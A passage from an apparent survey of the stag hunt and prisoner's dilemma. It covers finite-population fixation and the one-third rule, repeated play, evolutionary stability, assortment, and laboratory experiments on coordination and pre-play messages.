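Hare can also be selected in very small populations. If a hare is worth 4.9, a single hare hunter among 49 stag hunters gets 4.9, while the stag hunters average 4.898 because one of them gets nothing. One error is then enough to move the population from stag to hare, while the reverse still takes two. In this example, hare is selected in populations of up to 50.

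Binmore and Samuelson obtain the efficient equilibrium in another way. Their players are "muddlers" who compare their payoff, plus a random shock, with a fixed aspiration level. A player who falls short abandons her action and copies someone chosen at random, occasionally making a mistake. Once one mistake introduces the other action, this noisy learning can spread it to everyone, so the population can switch equilibria much sooner than if many people had to err at once.

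What matters in this model is how payoffs translate into the chance of giving up. In a large population, the long-run odds of stag depend on the average, over all values of x, of

ln(chance that a hare hunter gives up / chance that a stag hunter gives up)

Stag is selected if this average is positive. Suppose the chance of giving up falls in a straight line as the average payoff rises:

| Chance of giving up at a payoff of 0 | At 3 | At 5 | Average of the logarithm | Selected |
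|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41.2% | 2% | +0.03 | Stag |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | −0.05 | Hare |

In the first row, hunters almost never give up stag when everyone hunts it, and this outweighs the larger range of x over which hare does better. In the second row, hunters are more likely to abandon a strategy that gives a good payoff, so hare prevails. The two rows have the same stag hunt and the same risk-dominant equilibrium, and differ only in how satisfied hunters are with their payoffs.

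### One mutant in a finite population

Biologists studying finite populations usually ask instead how likely a single mutant's descendants are to take over. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues answer this question with the Moran process in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. In each step, one individual is chosen to reproduce, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. The population size N stays constant, and without further mutation one type eventually takes over.

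Let i be the number of stag hunters, F_i their average payoff and G_i that of the hare hunters. The fitness of each type is

f_i = 1 − w + wF_i and g_i = 1 − w + wG_i

where w, between 0 and 1, measures how much the game matters for reproduction. When the number of stag hunters next changes, the odds that it rises rather than falls are f_i to g_i. Let φ_i be the probability that stag takes over from i stag hunters. Averaging over the next change gives

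φ_(i+1) − φ_i = (g_i/f_i)(φ_i − φ_(i−1))

Each increase in φ is thus the previous one multiplied by g_i/f_i. The first increase, from φ_0 = 0 to φ_1, is the fixation probability ρ of a single stag hunter, and all the increases must add up to 1. This gives

ρ = 1/(1 + Σ (g_1/f_1)(g_2/f_2)…(g_k/f_k)), summing over k from 1 to N − 1

If the game has no effect on fitness, every ratio is 1 and ρ = 1/N. Selection is said to favour a mutant taking over if ρ > 1/N.

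### The one-third rule

When w is very small, g_i/f_i is approximately 1 − w(F_i − G_i). The payoff difference at i then appears in every product from k = i onward, which is N − i of them. A single stag hunter therefore does better than chance if

Σ (N − i)(F_i − G_i) > 0, summing over i from 1 to N − 1

In a large population, the payoff difference is (a + b)(x − x*), where x is the share of stag hunters, and each value of x has weight 1 − x. The average of x under these weights is 1/3. Because the payoff difference is linear in x, its weighted average is its value at x = 1/3, so the weighted sum is positive exactly when stag is the better action in a population with one-third stag hunters. This is the one-third rule of Nowak and colleagues: under weak selection, a lone stag hunter has a better-than-chance probability of taking over the population only if x* is below 1/3.

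At x = 1/3, stag is worth 5/3. With a hare worth 3, x* is 0.6 and a lone stag hunter does worse than chance. With a hare worth 1, x* is 0.2 and she does better. For finite populations the exact condition under weak selection is

R(N − 2) + S(2N − 1) > T(N + 1) + P(2N − 4)

This fails for every N when a hare is worth 3, but holds in any population of four or more when a hare is worth 1. The table gives the fixation probabilities for N = 100 and w = 0.001, where chance alone would give 1%.

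| Lone mutant | Everyone else | Probability of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunter, hare worth 3 | Hare hunters | 0.94% |
| Hare hunter, hare worth 3 | Stag hunters | 0.99% |
| Stag hunter, hare worth 1 | Hare hunters | 1.03% |
| Hare hunter, hare worth 1 | Stag hunters | 0.89% |
| Defector in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperators | 1.09% |
| Cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma | Defectors | 0.93% |

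In the prisoner's dilemma, selection favours a lone defector among cooperators in a population of any size, but never a lone cooperator among defectors. In the stag hunt with a hare worth 3, selection opposes both a lone hare hunter among stag hunters and a lone stag hunter among hare hunters, because a lone hare hunter is favoured in a large population only if x* is above 2/3. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) describes this case as selection opposing change, while *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* calls it bi-stability.

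Nowak and colleagues use the comparison with chance to define an ESS for finite populations. A mutant must have lower fitness than the residents when it first appears, and its probability of taking over must be below 1/N. With a hare worth 1, all-hare meets the first condition because a lone stag hunter gets nothing, but with weak selection it fails the second in any finite population of four or more. All-hare is therefore not an ESS in those populations, although it is one in an infinite population.

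The one-third rule compares a lone stag hunter's fixation probability with that of a neutral mutant, while risk dominance compares it with a lone hare hunter's. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the long-run odds of stag against hare equal the stag hunter's fixation probability divided by the hare hunter's. Taylor and colleagues show that this ratio is the product of all the f_i/g_i. Under weak selection in a large population, it is above 1 when x* is below 1/2. If a hare is worth 2, x* is 0.4, so a lone stag hunter is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant, but a lone hare hunter is even less likely to, and the population spends more of its time hunting stag.

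### Stronger selection and fewer games

When selection is weak, the population spends only slightly more time at hare than at stag. In the running stag hunt example with N = 100 and w = 0.001, the split is about 51% to 49%. At w = 0.1, the odds in favour of hare are about 186 to 1. The same increase in w makes selection against cooperation much stronger in the prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector then has about a 14% chance of taking over and a lone cooperator has about one chance in five million. At w = 1, a lone stag hunter has a fitness of zero and can never reproduce.

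The one-third rule can also fail when selection is strong. Taylor and colleagues, who set fitness equal to payoff, give an example with payoffs (2.9, 1.8, 2.2, 2), for which x* is 2/9. Selection favours a lone cooperator in populations of 10 to 76, but not in larger ones, because cooperators do worse while they are rare and this early stage lasts too long.

Fitness can also depend on just a few games. Sánchez, Cuesta and Roca simulated a Moran process for a stag hunt with payoffs (6, 0, 5, 1) in *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory*. Both margins are 1, so neither equilibrium is risk dominant and the basins should be equal. But when only one game took place between births, a population of 1,000 ended up hunting hare from every starting share of stag hunters they tried.

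After a single game, only the two players involved can have a positive payoff. If they chose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter reproduces. A stag hunter can therefore reproduce only if both players hunted stag, which has probability x², where x is the share of stag hunters. Since x² is below x, that share tends to fall. Random matching helps hare here because a pair of stag hunters produces only one offspring, while every mismatch produces a hare hunter. It helped stag when everyone copied the action with the best average, because one successful pair could convert the population.

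A similar bias appears whenever people compare themselves with someone they have just played against. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (Hauert and Miękisz, 2018) considers players who each have k partners, one of whom is the person they compare themselves with. In this report's stag hunt, a stag hunter who compares payoffs with a hare hunter always got nothing from their hunt together, which was one of her k hunts. Her average payoff is therefore 5x(k − 1)/k, and the break-even share rises from 0.6 to 0.6k/(k − 1). With four partners, that share is 0.8. With two, it is above 1, so every mixed population moves to hare.

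## When does a prisoner's dilemma turn into a stag hunt?

In most of the models so far, randomly paired strangers play a single game, and in the prisoner's dilemma nearly everyone usually ends up defecting. Cooperation can become stable if partners expect to meet again, or if cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. Either change can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but with some payoffs the second produces a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors instead.

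### Repeated play

Suppose the same two players play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and after each round another follows with probability δ. For now, each player has only two strategies: always defecting, and "grim", which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever. To compare matches of different expected lengths, we average payoffs per round, giving the first round weight 1 − δ and all later rounds together weight δ.

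With the running payoffs (3, 0, 5, 1), two grim players get 3 in every round and two defectors get 1. When a defector meets a grim player, the defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 afterwards, for an average of 5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ. The grim player gets 0 and then 1, for an average of δ.

| | Partner plays grim | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 3 | δ |
| Always defect | 5 − 4δ | 1 |

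The margins are therefore

a = 3 − (5 − 4δ) = 4δ − 2 and b = 1 − δ

Since b is always positive, the game is a stag hunt when a is also positive, which requires δ > 1/2. Grim is risk dominant when a > b, which requires δ > 3/5. Grim does better when the share of players using it exceeds x* = (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| δ | Expected rounds | a | b | Grim does better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 0.6 | never |
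| 0.55 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 6% |

Skyrms made this reduction with payoffs (3, 1, 4, 2) and δ = 0.6 to formalize an argument by Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes's "Foole" sees no reason to keep agreements, and Hobbes replies that a person who breaks one cannot expect others to accept him again. With Skyrms's numbers, x* is 2/3, so a population that starts half and half ends up defecting. Skyrms concludes that repetition turns the problem of cooperation into the stag hunt's problem of trust rather than solving it.

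A repeated prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they do know, nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect in it. Their choices in the round before then can't affect what happens in the last one, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

### When cooperation is possible but risky

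For any prisoner's dilemma, grim is an equilibrium when δ > (T − R)/(T − P) and risk dominant when δ > (T − R + P − S)/(T − S). The sucker's payoff S appears only in the second condition. If S falls from 0 to −5 in the running example, grim still becomes an equilibrium at δ = 1/2, but it isn't risk dominant until δ exceeds 0.8.

Dal Bó and colleagues credit the use of risk dominance here to Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, who measure how risky a cooperative equilibrium is by comparing it with the one safe equilibrium, in which everyone always defects. In an earlier version of the paper, Spagnolo and Blonski pointed out that standard models of collusion between firms ignore what a player gets when cheated. They found that for a significant range of payoffs and discount factors, cooperation is an equilibrium but always defecting risk dominates it. (Experiments on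 repeated games also find that cooperation is related to the size of its basin of attraction.)

### What happens when other strategies can appear

Real players can use more than two strategies. For example, they can cooperate unconditionally. An unconditional cooperator gets 3 against a grim player or another unconditional cooperator, and so does a grim player. Neither type has an advantage, so grim is not an ESS, and in a finite population the share of unconditional cooperators can drift up by chance. This drift matters because unconditional cooperators never punish defection.

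When δ = 0.9, a lone defector averages 5 against unconditional cooperators and 1.4 against grim players, so it earns more than the cooperators' average of 3 once unconditional cooperators make up more than 44% of the population. If a few defectors appear when unconditional cooperators make up 60%, replicator dynamics carry the defectors up to about a fifth of the population. But they harm unconditional cooperators more than grim players, and as the unconditional cooperators dwindle, defecting loses its advantage. The defectors then die out, leaving a population that is about three-quarters grim. Solving the equations shows that a few defectors take over for good only if unconditional cooperators start above 8/9 of the population. If a few defectors keep appearing, they can therefore protect cooperation by interrupting the drift toward unconditional cooperation.

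A population of defectors has a similar weakness. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe how cooperation can emerge through suspicious tit-for-tat, a strategy that defects first and then copies the partner's last move. Among defectors it always defects, so it earns the same payoff as they do and can spread by chance. A third strategy, which cooperates twice before it starts copying, can then cooperate with the suspicious players from the second round on. At δ = 0.9 with the running payoffs, it averages 2.7 against them and 0.81 against defectors, while everyone else gets 1. It can invade once about 10% of the population is suspicious.

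García and van Veelen call such two-step routes indirect invasions and report a theorem that every equilibrium of the repeated game is open to one if the game is likely enough to continue. In their simulations, where mutation could produce strategies of any complexity, populations of 512 and 1,024 cycled between cooperation and defection.

The choice of which strategies to include can also bias a model's predictions. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, simulated a population of 20 with three strategies: unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Predicted cooperation fell modestly when they added the other strategies that respond only to the partner's last move.

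### Is any strategy evolutionarily stable?

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that no pure strategy, including grim, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated game. Their result undercut Robert Axelrod's conclusion that strategies of reciprocal cooperation are evolutionarily stable.

A pure strategy specifies a move for every possible history of play, but two players who both use it and never make mistakes go through only one of those histories. A mutant can make the same moves along that history and different ones elsewhere. It then ties with the incumbents, who therefore fail the second condition for an ESS. If a third strategy leads players into the other histories, the mutant may do better than the incumbents.

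For example, suppose mutation keeps bringing a few suspicious tit-for-tat players into a grim population with δ = 0.9. A grim player responds to their opening defection by defecting forever, and averages 1.26 against them. A more patient mutant, who defects only after two defections in a row, keeps cooperating and averages 2.7. The patient mutant does as well as grim against everyone else, so it spreads. The patient strategy isn't safe either, because a player who defects in every other round can exploit it.

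This result changes if players sometimes defect or cooperate by accident, because every sequence of moves then occurs occasionally, and strategies that differ only in rare situations no longer tie. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) proves that a pure strategy can then be an ESS if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Unconditional defection and a modified tit-for-tat both meet this condition, so the repeated game can have a defecting ESS and a cooperative one, as the stag hunt does.

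Grim meets the condition too when δ > 1/2, if we change it so that a player who defects by accident also keeps defecting. But this version sustains cooperation poorly. If each player defects by accident in 1% of rounds, about 18% of ten-round matches contain at least one accident, and cooperation never resumes in those matches.

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after getting R or T and switches after getting S or P, so a single defection leads to one round of mutual defection and then a return to cooperation. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports that it is an ESS when errors are rare and the benefits of cooperation are large enough. They aren't large enough in the running example, where a player who defects once gets 5 and then 1 instead of 3 and 3, which is worth more because the 5 comes first. If T is 4, defecting once is worse than cooperating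 when δ is above 1/2. The result also requires simultaneous moves. When players take turns, the stable cooperative strategies with such short memories all involve randomising, and none is an ESS.

Another response is to use a weaker condition than an ESS. A neutrally stable strategy does at least as well as any rare mutant, but need not do better. Grim is neutrally stable when δ > 1/2, and so is always defecting. Infinitely many strategies are neutrally stable, with very different levels of cooperation, so the condition does little to narrow the prediction. One could also allow drift within a group of strategies as long as the group drives out all other strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a group an evolutionarily stable set. García and van Veelen's theorem rules this out for the full repeated game without mistakes, because drift within the group can always lead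 to a population that an outside strategy can invade.

The two-strategy table gives the right condition for cooperation to be an equilibrium and the right threshold when grim competes only with defection. It is little help in predicting how long cooperation will last once other strategies can appear.

### When a defector can start again

Grim also depends on a defector being stuck with the partner he has cheated. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies what happens when the relationship starts afresh instead. Each player follows a fixed sequence of m moves, then repeats the last one forever. If two partners' moves differ, both restart their sequences.

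Players can't sustain immediate cooperation here, because a defector would get 5 in every round. Cooperation has to come after a "hazing period" of mutual defection, which lowers the payoff from starting again. With the running payoffs, one round of hazing isn't enough. A player who always defects when cooperation is due gets 1, 5, 1, 5 and so on. This averages 3 without discounting, and it beats waiting for cooperation if later rounds count for slightly less. With two rounds of hazing, the same player gets 1, 1, 5 repeatedly, which averages only 2.33.

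Russell and colleagues prove the following results for replicator dynamics. They use a discount factor, which plays the same role as δ:

- When δ is close to 1, the running payoffs give no cooperative equilibrium in pure strategies for sequences of one or two moves. For longer ones, there are 2^(m − 3) cooperative equilibria besides permanent defection, all of them strict.
- With three moves, the only possible cooperative equilibrium is defect, defect, cooperate, and it is stable when δ is above about 0.618. At δ = 0.9, a population containing all eight sequences converges to it if there are fewer than 1.42 permanent defectors for each player using it. If there are more, everyone ends up defecting. The shares of the other six sequences don't matter.
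- As sequences get longer and δ approaches 1, the share of starting states that lead to permanent defection shrinks to zero.

With three moves, the contest between the cooperative sequence and permanent defection is again a stag hunt. At δ = 0.9 its margins are about 0.42 and 0.30, so the cooperative sequence must make up more than 41% of the two types, compared with 6% for grim. Longer hazing lowers the threshold toward 6%, because repeating a very long hazing period is almost as bad as permanent punishment.

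The kind of neutral drift that undermines grim can't occur in this model, because two different sequences always produce different moves when they meet, so a mutant's differences always show up in play. The convergence results therefore don't contradict Boyd and Lorberbaum, whose players can base their moves on anything that has happened.

Avoiding permanent defection also doesn't guarantee an efficient outcome. In simulations with seven moves, sequences with long hazing periods had the largest basins. At δ = 0.9, the average payoff is 2.62 with two rounds of hazing but only 2.06 with six. If partners who agree still have to start again by accident with probability ε in each round, a cooperative sequence can be stable only if ε is below (R − P)/(T − P), which is 1/2 here. Even then, the proof that the basin of defection vanishes no longer works.

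### Meeting one's own type

Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, argues that every explanation of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma either changes the game or makes the pairing non-random. If pairing is random, cooperators and defectors face the same mix of partners, and defectors do better against any mix. Repetition also fits this argument if we look at single moves instead of whole strategies. In a population of half grim-trigger players and half defectors, with δ = 0.9, about 91% of cooperative moves meet cooperation, compared with about 3% of defections.

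Assortment produces this correlation directly. Iyer and Killingback (2020), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions*, assume that a player meets someone of the same type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. Cooperators then average rR + (1 − r)[xR + (1 − x)S], and defectors average rP + (1 − r)[xT + (1 − x)P]. The advantage of cooperating is

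r(R − P) + (1 − r)[ax − b(1 − x)]

The second term is the usual advantage, and the first is what cooperators gain from meeting each other while defectors meet each other. To find the stable outcomes, we only need the sign at each end:

- When almost everyone cooperates, cooperating is better if r > (T − R)/(T − P).
- When almost everyone defects, cooperating is better if r > (P − S)/(R − S).

In the running example the thresholds are 1/2 and 1/3. If r is between them, cooperators and defectors can each invade a population of the other. The population then settles at a stable mixture, as in Hawk–Dove, in which the fraction of cooperators is x = (3r − 1)/(1 − r).

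With payoffs (4, 0, 5, 2), the thresholds swap order. If r is between 1/3 and 1/2, neither type can invade the other, so all-cooperate and all-defect are both stable, as in a stag hunt. The boundary between their basins of attraction is at x = (2 − 4r)/(1 − r).

| r | (3, 0, 5, 1) | (4, 0, 5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | All defect | All defect |
| 0.4 | Stable mixture, 33% cooperate | Two stable outcomes, boundary at 67% |
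| 0.45 | Stable mixture, 64% cooperate | Two stable outcomes, boundary at 36% |
| 0.6 | All cooperate | All cooperate |

The difference comes from the sign of a + b. As x rises, the advantage of cooperating changes at the rate (1 − r)(a + b), so assortment can flatten this slope but not reverse it. In the running example, a + b = −2 + 1 = −1, so cooperating becomes less attractive as cooperators become more common, which limits their spread. With (4, 0, 5, 2), a + b = −1 + 2 = 1, so cooperating becomes more attractive as it spreads, and a population with enough cooperators gains more of them.

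If a + b = 0, the two thresholds are equal, so the population switches from all-defect to all-cooperate at a single value of r. This happens when cooperating always costs the player c and gives the partner B, whatever the partner does. Cooperation then spreads if rB > c, which is Hamilton's rule from the biology of kinship. For example, payoffs (3, 0, 4, 1) give c = 1 and B = 3, so cooperation spreads if r > 1/3.

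The threshold for keeping defectors out, (T − R)/(T − P), is the same for assortment r as for δ in the repeated game, because in both cases a lone defector among cooperators gets T part of the time and P the rest. Repetition alone never lets grim invade a population of defectors, because a lone grim player gets S in the first round and P after that, which is worse than the P that defectors get from each other in every round. With assortment, cooperation can spread from a very small start, because a rare cooperator sometimes meets another cooperator and gets R.

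### Where assortment comes from

*Positive negative selective assortment* distinguishes assortment that comes from a population's structure, such as offspring staying near their parents, from assortment that comes from players choosing their partners.

John Maynard Smith's haystack model is an example of the first kind. Field mice settle in haystacks at random in the autumn, play the prisoner's dilemma and breed there for several generations, and scatter in the spring. Skyrms, following Ted Bergstrom, treats the number of descendants each founder has in the spring as the payoff of a larger game. Suppose each haystack has two founders and each mouse leaves as many offspring as its average payoff in the running example. After two generations, two cooperative founders have 9 descendants each, and two defectors have 1 each. If a cooperator and a defector share a haystack, the cooperator leaves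 no offspring and the defector leaves 5, each of which leaves 1. The founders' game is therefore (9, 0, 5, 1), a stag hunt with x* = 0.2. If the mice scattered after one generation, the founders' game would be the original prisoner's dilemma.

Skyrms describes a model of partner choice, developed with Robin Pemantle, in which members of a small group hunt either stag or hare. They visit each other at random at first, but become more likely to return to partners with whom they did well. Stag hunters learn to visit other stag hunters, which leaves the hare hunters with each other. The outcome then depends on how people revise their strategies. If they occasionally copy whoever is doing best, and change partners much faster than strategies, the whole group gradually takes up stag. If they instead choose the best reply to their last partner, the group splits permanently into stag hunters and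 hare hunters who never meet.

Repetition and assortment support cooperation more effectively together. At δ = 0.9, a rare grim player among defectors averages 3r + 0.9(1 − r), which is more than the defectors' payoff of 1 if r is above about 4.8%. In the one-shot game, cooperators need r above 33% to invade and above 50% to take over. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* finds more generally that a little assortment is enough for selection to favour high levels of cooperation in repeated games.

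The assortment also does not have to last. If it disappears after grim has taken over, defectors still do worse as long as more than 6% of the population plays grim and few of the rest cooperate unconditionally. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperation collapses as soon as the assortment disappears.

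## Which equilibrium do people reach in experiments?

Experimenters usually present both games as tables of points, without the stories, and pay people according to the points they earn. In the stag hunt, groups often end up at the worse equilibrium. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate more than a third of the time on average, although cooperation isn't part of any equilibrium.

### Groups that start with stag and drift to hare

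Cooper, DeJong and colleagues ran the first stag hunt experiment, reported in *Communication in coordination games* (1992). Apart from scale, its payoffs were (5, 0, 4, 4), so a player needed to be 80% sure that her partner would choose stag before it was worth choosing herself. Thirty people played 22 rounds with changing partners. When they couldn't send messages, they mostly chose hare.

Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck (2001) kept the break-even share at 0.8 but varied the penalty for choosing the wrong reply. Their 192 participants played in groups of eight, with eight groups for each of three games. Everyone played 75 rounds with randomly changing partners.

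| Penalty | (R, S, T, P) | a | b | Stag in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | (45, 0, 35, 40) | 10 | 40 | 5% |
| Medium | (45, 0, 40, 20) | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| Small | (45, 0, 42, 12) | 3 | 12 | 44% |

All three games have the same best replies and the same mixed-equilibrium payoff of 36. In the first round 63% of people chose stag, which is below the 80% needed to make stag the better choice, so hare already paid more on average. The share choosing stag then fell in every game, but much less where the penalty was small.

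Stag hunting lasted mostly in the small-penalty game, although the logit rule, under which people err more often when less is at stake, predicts that stag is most fragile there. Under this rule, shrinking the payoff differences has the same effect as raising the noise η, which eventually eliminates the high-stag state. That state survives until η reaches about 2.6 in the large-penalty game but is gone by 0.8 in the small-penalty game.

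With enough noise, the rule roughly fits the final averages but not the earlier rounds. If η is about 12.7, none of the games has a high-stag state, the remaining stag choices are mistakes, and the predicted shares of stag are 5%, 25% and 38%. But someone that prone to error would choose stag at most 56% of the time in the small-penalty game, even if she were certain that her partner would choose it too. In the eighth round of that game, 71% of people chose stag, counting a later experiment with equivalent payoffs.

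Slow learning is a simpler explanation. Under the replicator equation, the population follows the same path in all three games, but 3.3 times faster with the large penalty than with the small one. Some of the small-penalty groups may not have finished moving to hare. The games also differ in the advantage of mutual stag over mutual hare, which is 5 points with the large penalty, 25 with the medium one and 33 with the small one. People may have kept choosing stag because they had more to gain from it, so the experiment doesn't show that the penalty caused the whole difference.

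### Eight experiments pooled

Dal Bó and colleagues combined data from eight stag hunt experiments, including these two, with 970 participants and 18 sets of payoffs. None of the experiments let participants message each other or kept the same partners together throughout. The shortest lasted eight rounds, so the comparison uses the first round and the eighth.

Stag became less common as the break-even share rose, and this relationship grew stronger as people gained experience. In the two games where stag was risk dominant, 96% and 100% of people chose it in the eighth round. In the games where hare was risk dominant, sessions ranged from nobody choosing stag to everybody choosing it. A group can therefore coordinate on stag even when it isn't risk dominant, at least for a while.

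The games below all have the same break-even share, x* = 0.8, but they produced very different results. The first column gives b, the loss from hunting stag against a hare hunter, as a multiple of R − P, the gain when both players switch from hare to stag.

| b ÷ (R − P) | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 75% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 72% | 55% |
| 4 | 41% | 13% |
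| 8 | 53% | 31% |

People choose stag more often when the possible loss is small compared with the gain from coordinating, which the break-even share alone doesn't capture. The last two rows are out of order, possibly because of how the experiments were designed. In a group of eight that plays 75 rounds, each pair meets about eleven times, so players have some reason to build trust. In the fourth row's experiments, the same two people met much less often. Dal Bó and colleagues find that, among games with this break-even share, stag was more common where pairs could expect to meet more often.

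### Sixteen stag hunts on one screen

Most of the earlier experiments used break-even shares between 2/3 and 0.8, which left little evidence about games that favour stag. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore designed a new experiment in which 70 students played 16 stag hunts at once, for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Mutual stag gave 90 points and mutual hare 60. T was 25, 45, 65 or 85, and S was 10, 20, 30 or 40. The table shows how many people chose stag in the last round, with the break-even share in brackets.

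| | b = 20 | b = 30 | b = 40 | b = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 5 | 50% (0.80) | 21% (0.86) | 11% (0.89) | 9% (0.91) |
| a = 25 | 84% (0.44) | 36% (0.55) | 20% (0.62) | 10% (0.67) |
| a = 45 | 96% (0.31) | 80% (0.40) | 40% (0.47) | 19% (0.53) |
| a = 65 | 97% (0.24) | 96% (0.32) | 91% (0.38) | 57% (0.43) |

As stag's basin of attraction, 1 − x*, grew from 0.09 to 0.77, the share of people choosing stag rose from 9% to 97%. Payoff dominance predicts stag in every game, but a majority chose it in only seven. Risk dominance predicted choices better, but not reliably. For example, stag is risk dominant when a = 45 and b = 40, but only 40% chose it, and hare is risk dominant when a = 5 and b = 20, but 50% chose stag.

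The mixed equilibrium fits the results worst. It predicts that 91% of players would choose stag in the game where 9% did, and 24% in the game where 97% did. When stag became more attractive, players chose it more often, but the mixed equilibrium predicts that they would choose it less often.

The break-even share x* is more useful as a boundary between basins of attraction. Under any rule that favours the better-paid action, stag should spread if its first-round share is above x* and decline if it is below. This correctly predicts the direction of change between the first and last rounds in 13 of the 16 games. For instance, when a = 25 and b = 20, 73% of players started with stag, above the break-even share of 44%, and the share rose to 84%. When a = 25 and b = 40, 47% started with stag, below the break-even share of 62%, and the share fell to 20%.

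In the three exceptions, the share choosing stag started above the boundary but fell. The largest miss was the game with a = 65 and b = 50, where the average share fell from 63% to 57% although the boundary was at 43%. Sessions of this game diverged, with stag rising above 90% in one and falling below 20% in another. Groups that start on different sides of an unstable point should diverge like this, but small groups can also cross it by chance.

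Attitudes to risk don't seem to explain the results. Another 70 students played for lottery tickets instead of money, so 60 points meant a 60% chance of winning $35. With only two possible prizes, even a risk-averse person who follows expected-utility theory should maximise the chance of the larger one. These students made almost the same choices as people who were paid money for their points.

Dal Bó and colleagues gave two of the 16 games to new groups who played nothing else, and stag was considerably more common in both than when people played many games at once. In one of them (a = 25, b = 40), hare is risk dominant and stag had declined to 20% when people played it alongside other games, but stag could rise to high levels when they played it by itself. The number of possible actions wasn't the reason, because versions with five actions gave similar results to versions with two. There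 is some evidence that the games next to a game on the screen affected how people played it. In the first round, people chose stag more often when those adjacent games were more favourable to stag.

### How long would a session have to be?

These experiments can show which way a group moves from its starting point. They provide much less evidence about which equilibrium would last if players kept making mistakes, which is the subject of stochastic stability theory.

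The experiment by Battalio and his co-authors used groups of eight and a break-even share of 0.8, so stag was worthwhile only if at least six of a person's seven possible partners chose it. If everyone played the best reply to the others' choices in the previous round but made a mistake 5% of the time, two mistakes in the same round would be enough to move an all-stag group to hare. This would happen about once in 17 rounds. Moving an all-hare group to stag would take seven simultaneous mistakes, which would happen about once in 170 million rounds.

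A 75-round session is therefore long enough to see an all-stag group collapse, but not an all-hare group. But if people make mistakes only 1% of the time, an all-stag group lasts about 370 rounds on average and would probably look stable for the whole session. A group still hunting stag in the last round could be at a lasting equilibrium, or its members could just have been careful or lucky.

Small groups also cause a statistical problem. People in the same group influence one another, so 64 people in eight groups provide closer to eight observations of where a population settles than 64. The difference between 25% and 44% could come from just one or two groups.

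### Do people choose stag because it is better for everyone?

In most stag hunts, changing a payoff changes both how risky stag is and how much people gain by coordinating on it. Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, varied the two separately. One measure captured each player's own incentives, and the other how a player's choice affects the partner. Participants worked through lists of one-shot choices without learning the results, and reported what they expected others to do.

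Payoff dominance and risk dominance each independently affected players' choices. Players' expectations about each other varied widely, and could explain their responses to risk dominance and most of their responses to payoff dominance. So when mutual stag becomes better for everyone, people choose stag more often mainly because they expect others to choose it. Concern for the partner, or a tendency to assume that others will act as they do, seems to play only a minor role.

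This partly supports both sides of the argument about Harsanyi and Selten's theory. Payoff dominance influences people even when it doesn't affect their own incentives, as Harsanyi and Selten expected. But it does so by changing players' uncertain beliefs, and doesn't make them confident enough to ignore the risk.

Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, combines payoff and risk in a single measure. It compares how strongly stag's higher payoff stands out with how strongly hare's lower risk does, and allows for individual tastes. In data from ten experiments, this measure predicted choices better than other selection criteria.

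Presentation can also matter. *Loss avoidance during social interactions* reports a set of one-shot stag hunts in which between 77% and 99% of people chose stag, depending on which outcomes were gains and which were losses. If only the zero point moves, standard theory predicts no effect, because the differences between payoffs stay the same.

### When players can send messages

Cooper and colleagues found that messages could overcome the preference for hare. Players always reached the better equilibrium when both announced what they intended to do, but sometimes failed to reach it when only one did.

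Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, found the opposite ranking. The 136 participants played 15 rounds online with changing partners. Each player got 9 if both chose stag and 7 if both chose hare. Over the last five rounds, pairs reached mutual stag this often:

| | No messages | One player sends | Both send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain from stag | 20% | 90% | 51% |
| Only one gains from stag | 2% | 27% | 28% |

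With one sender, players announced stag in 92% of messages, and both players nearly always followed the message. With two senders, players chose stag only if both had announced it, which happened in 62% of pairs. A second message can reassure a nervous player, but it also gives players another chance to signal doubt. Which effect is stronger seems to vary between games and groups.

In the second row of the table, mutual stag gave one player 11 and the other 7. The total was the same as before, but the player who got 7 did no better than at mutual hare. Most messages then announced hare, even those from the player who would have gained from mutual stag. When only one player sent a message, pairs still followed it at least 80% of the time. Messages failed to produce mutual stag mainly because people didn't propose it, rather than because their partners didn't believe them.

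Aumann argued that a promise to hunt stag conveys no information. In a direct laboratory test of his argument, people coordinated well if the sender chose the message before the action, which is some evidence against his view. They appeared to behave differently when the sender chose the action first, as Farrell had predicted. But this difference also suggests that Aumann identified a real problem, since a message is less useful when the sender has already decided what to do.

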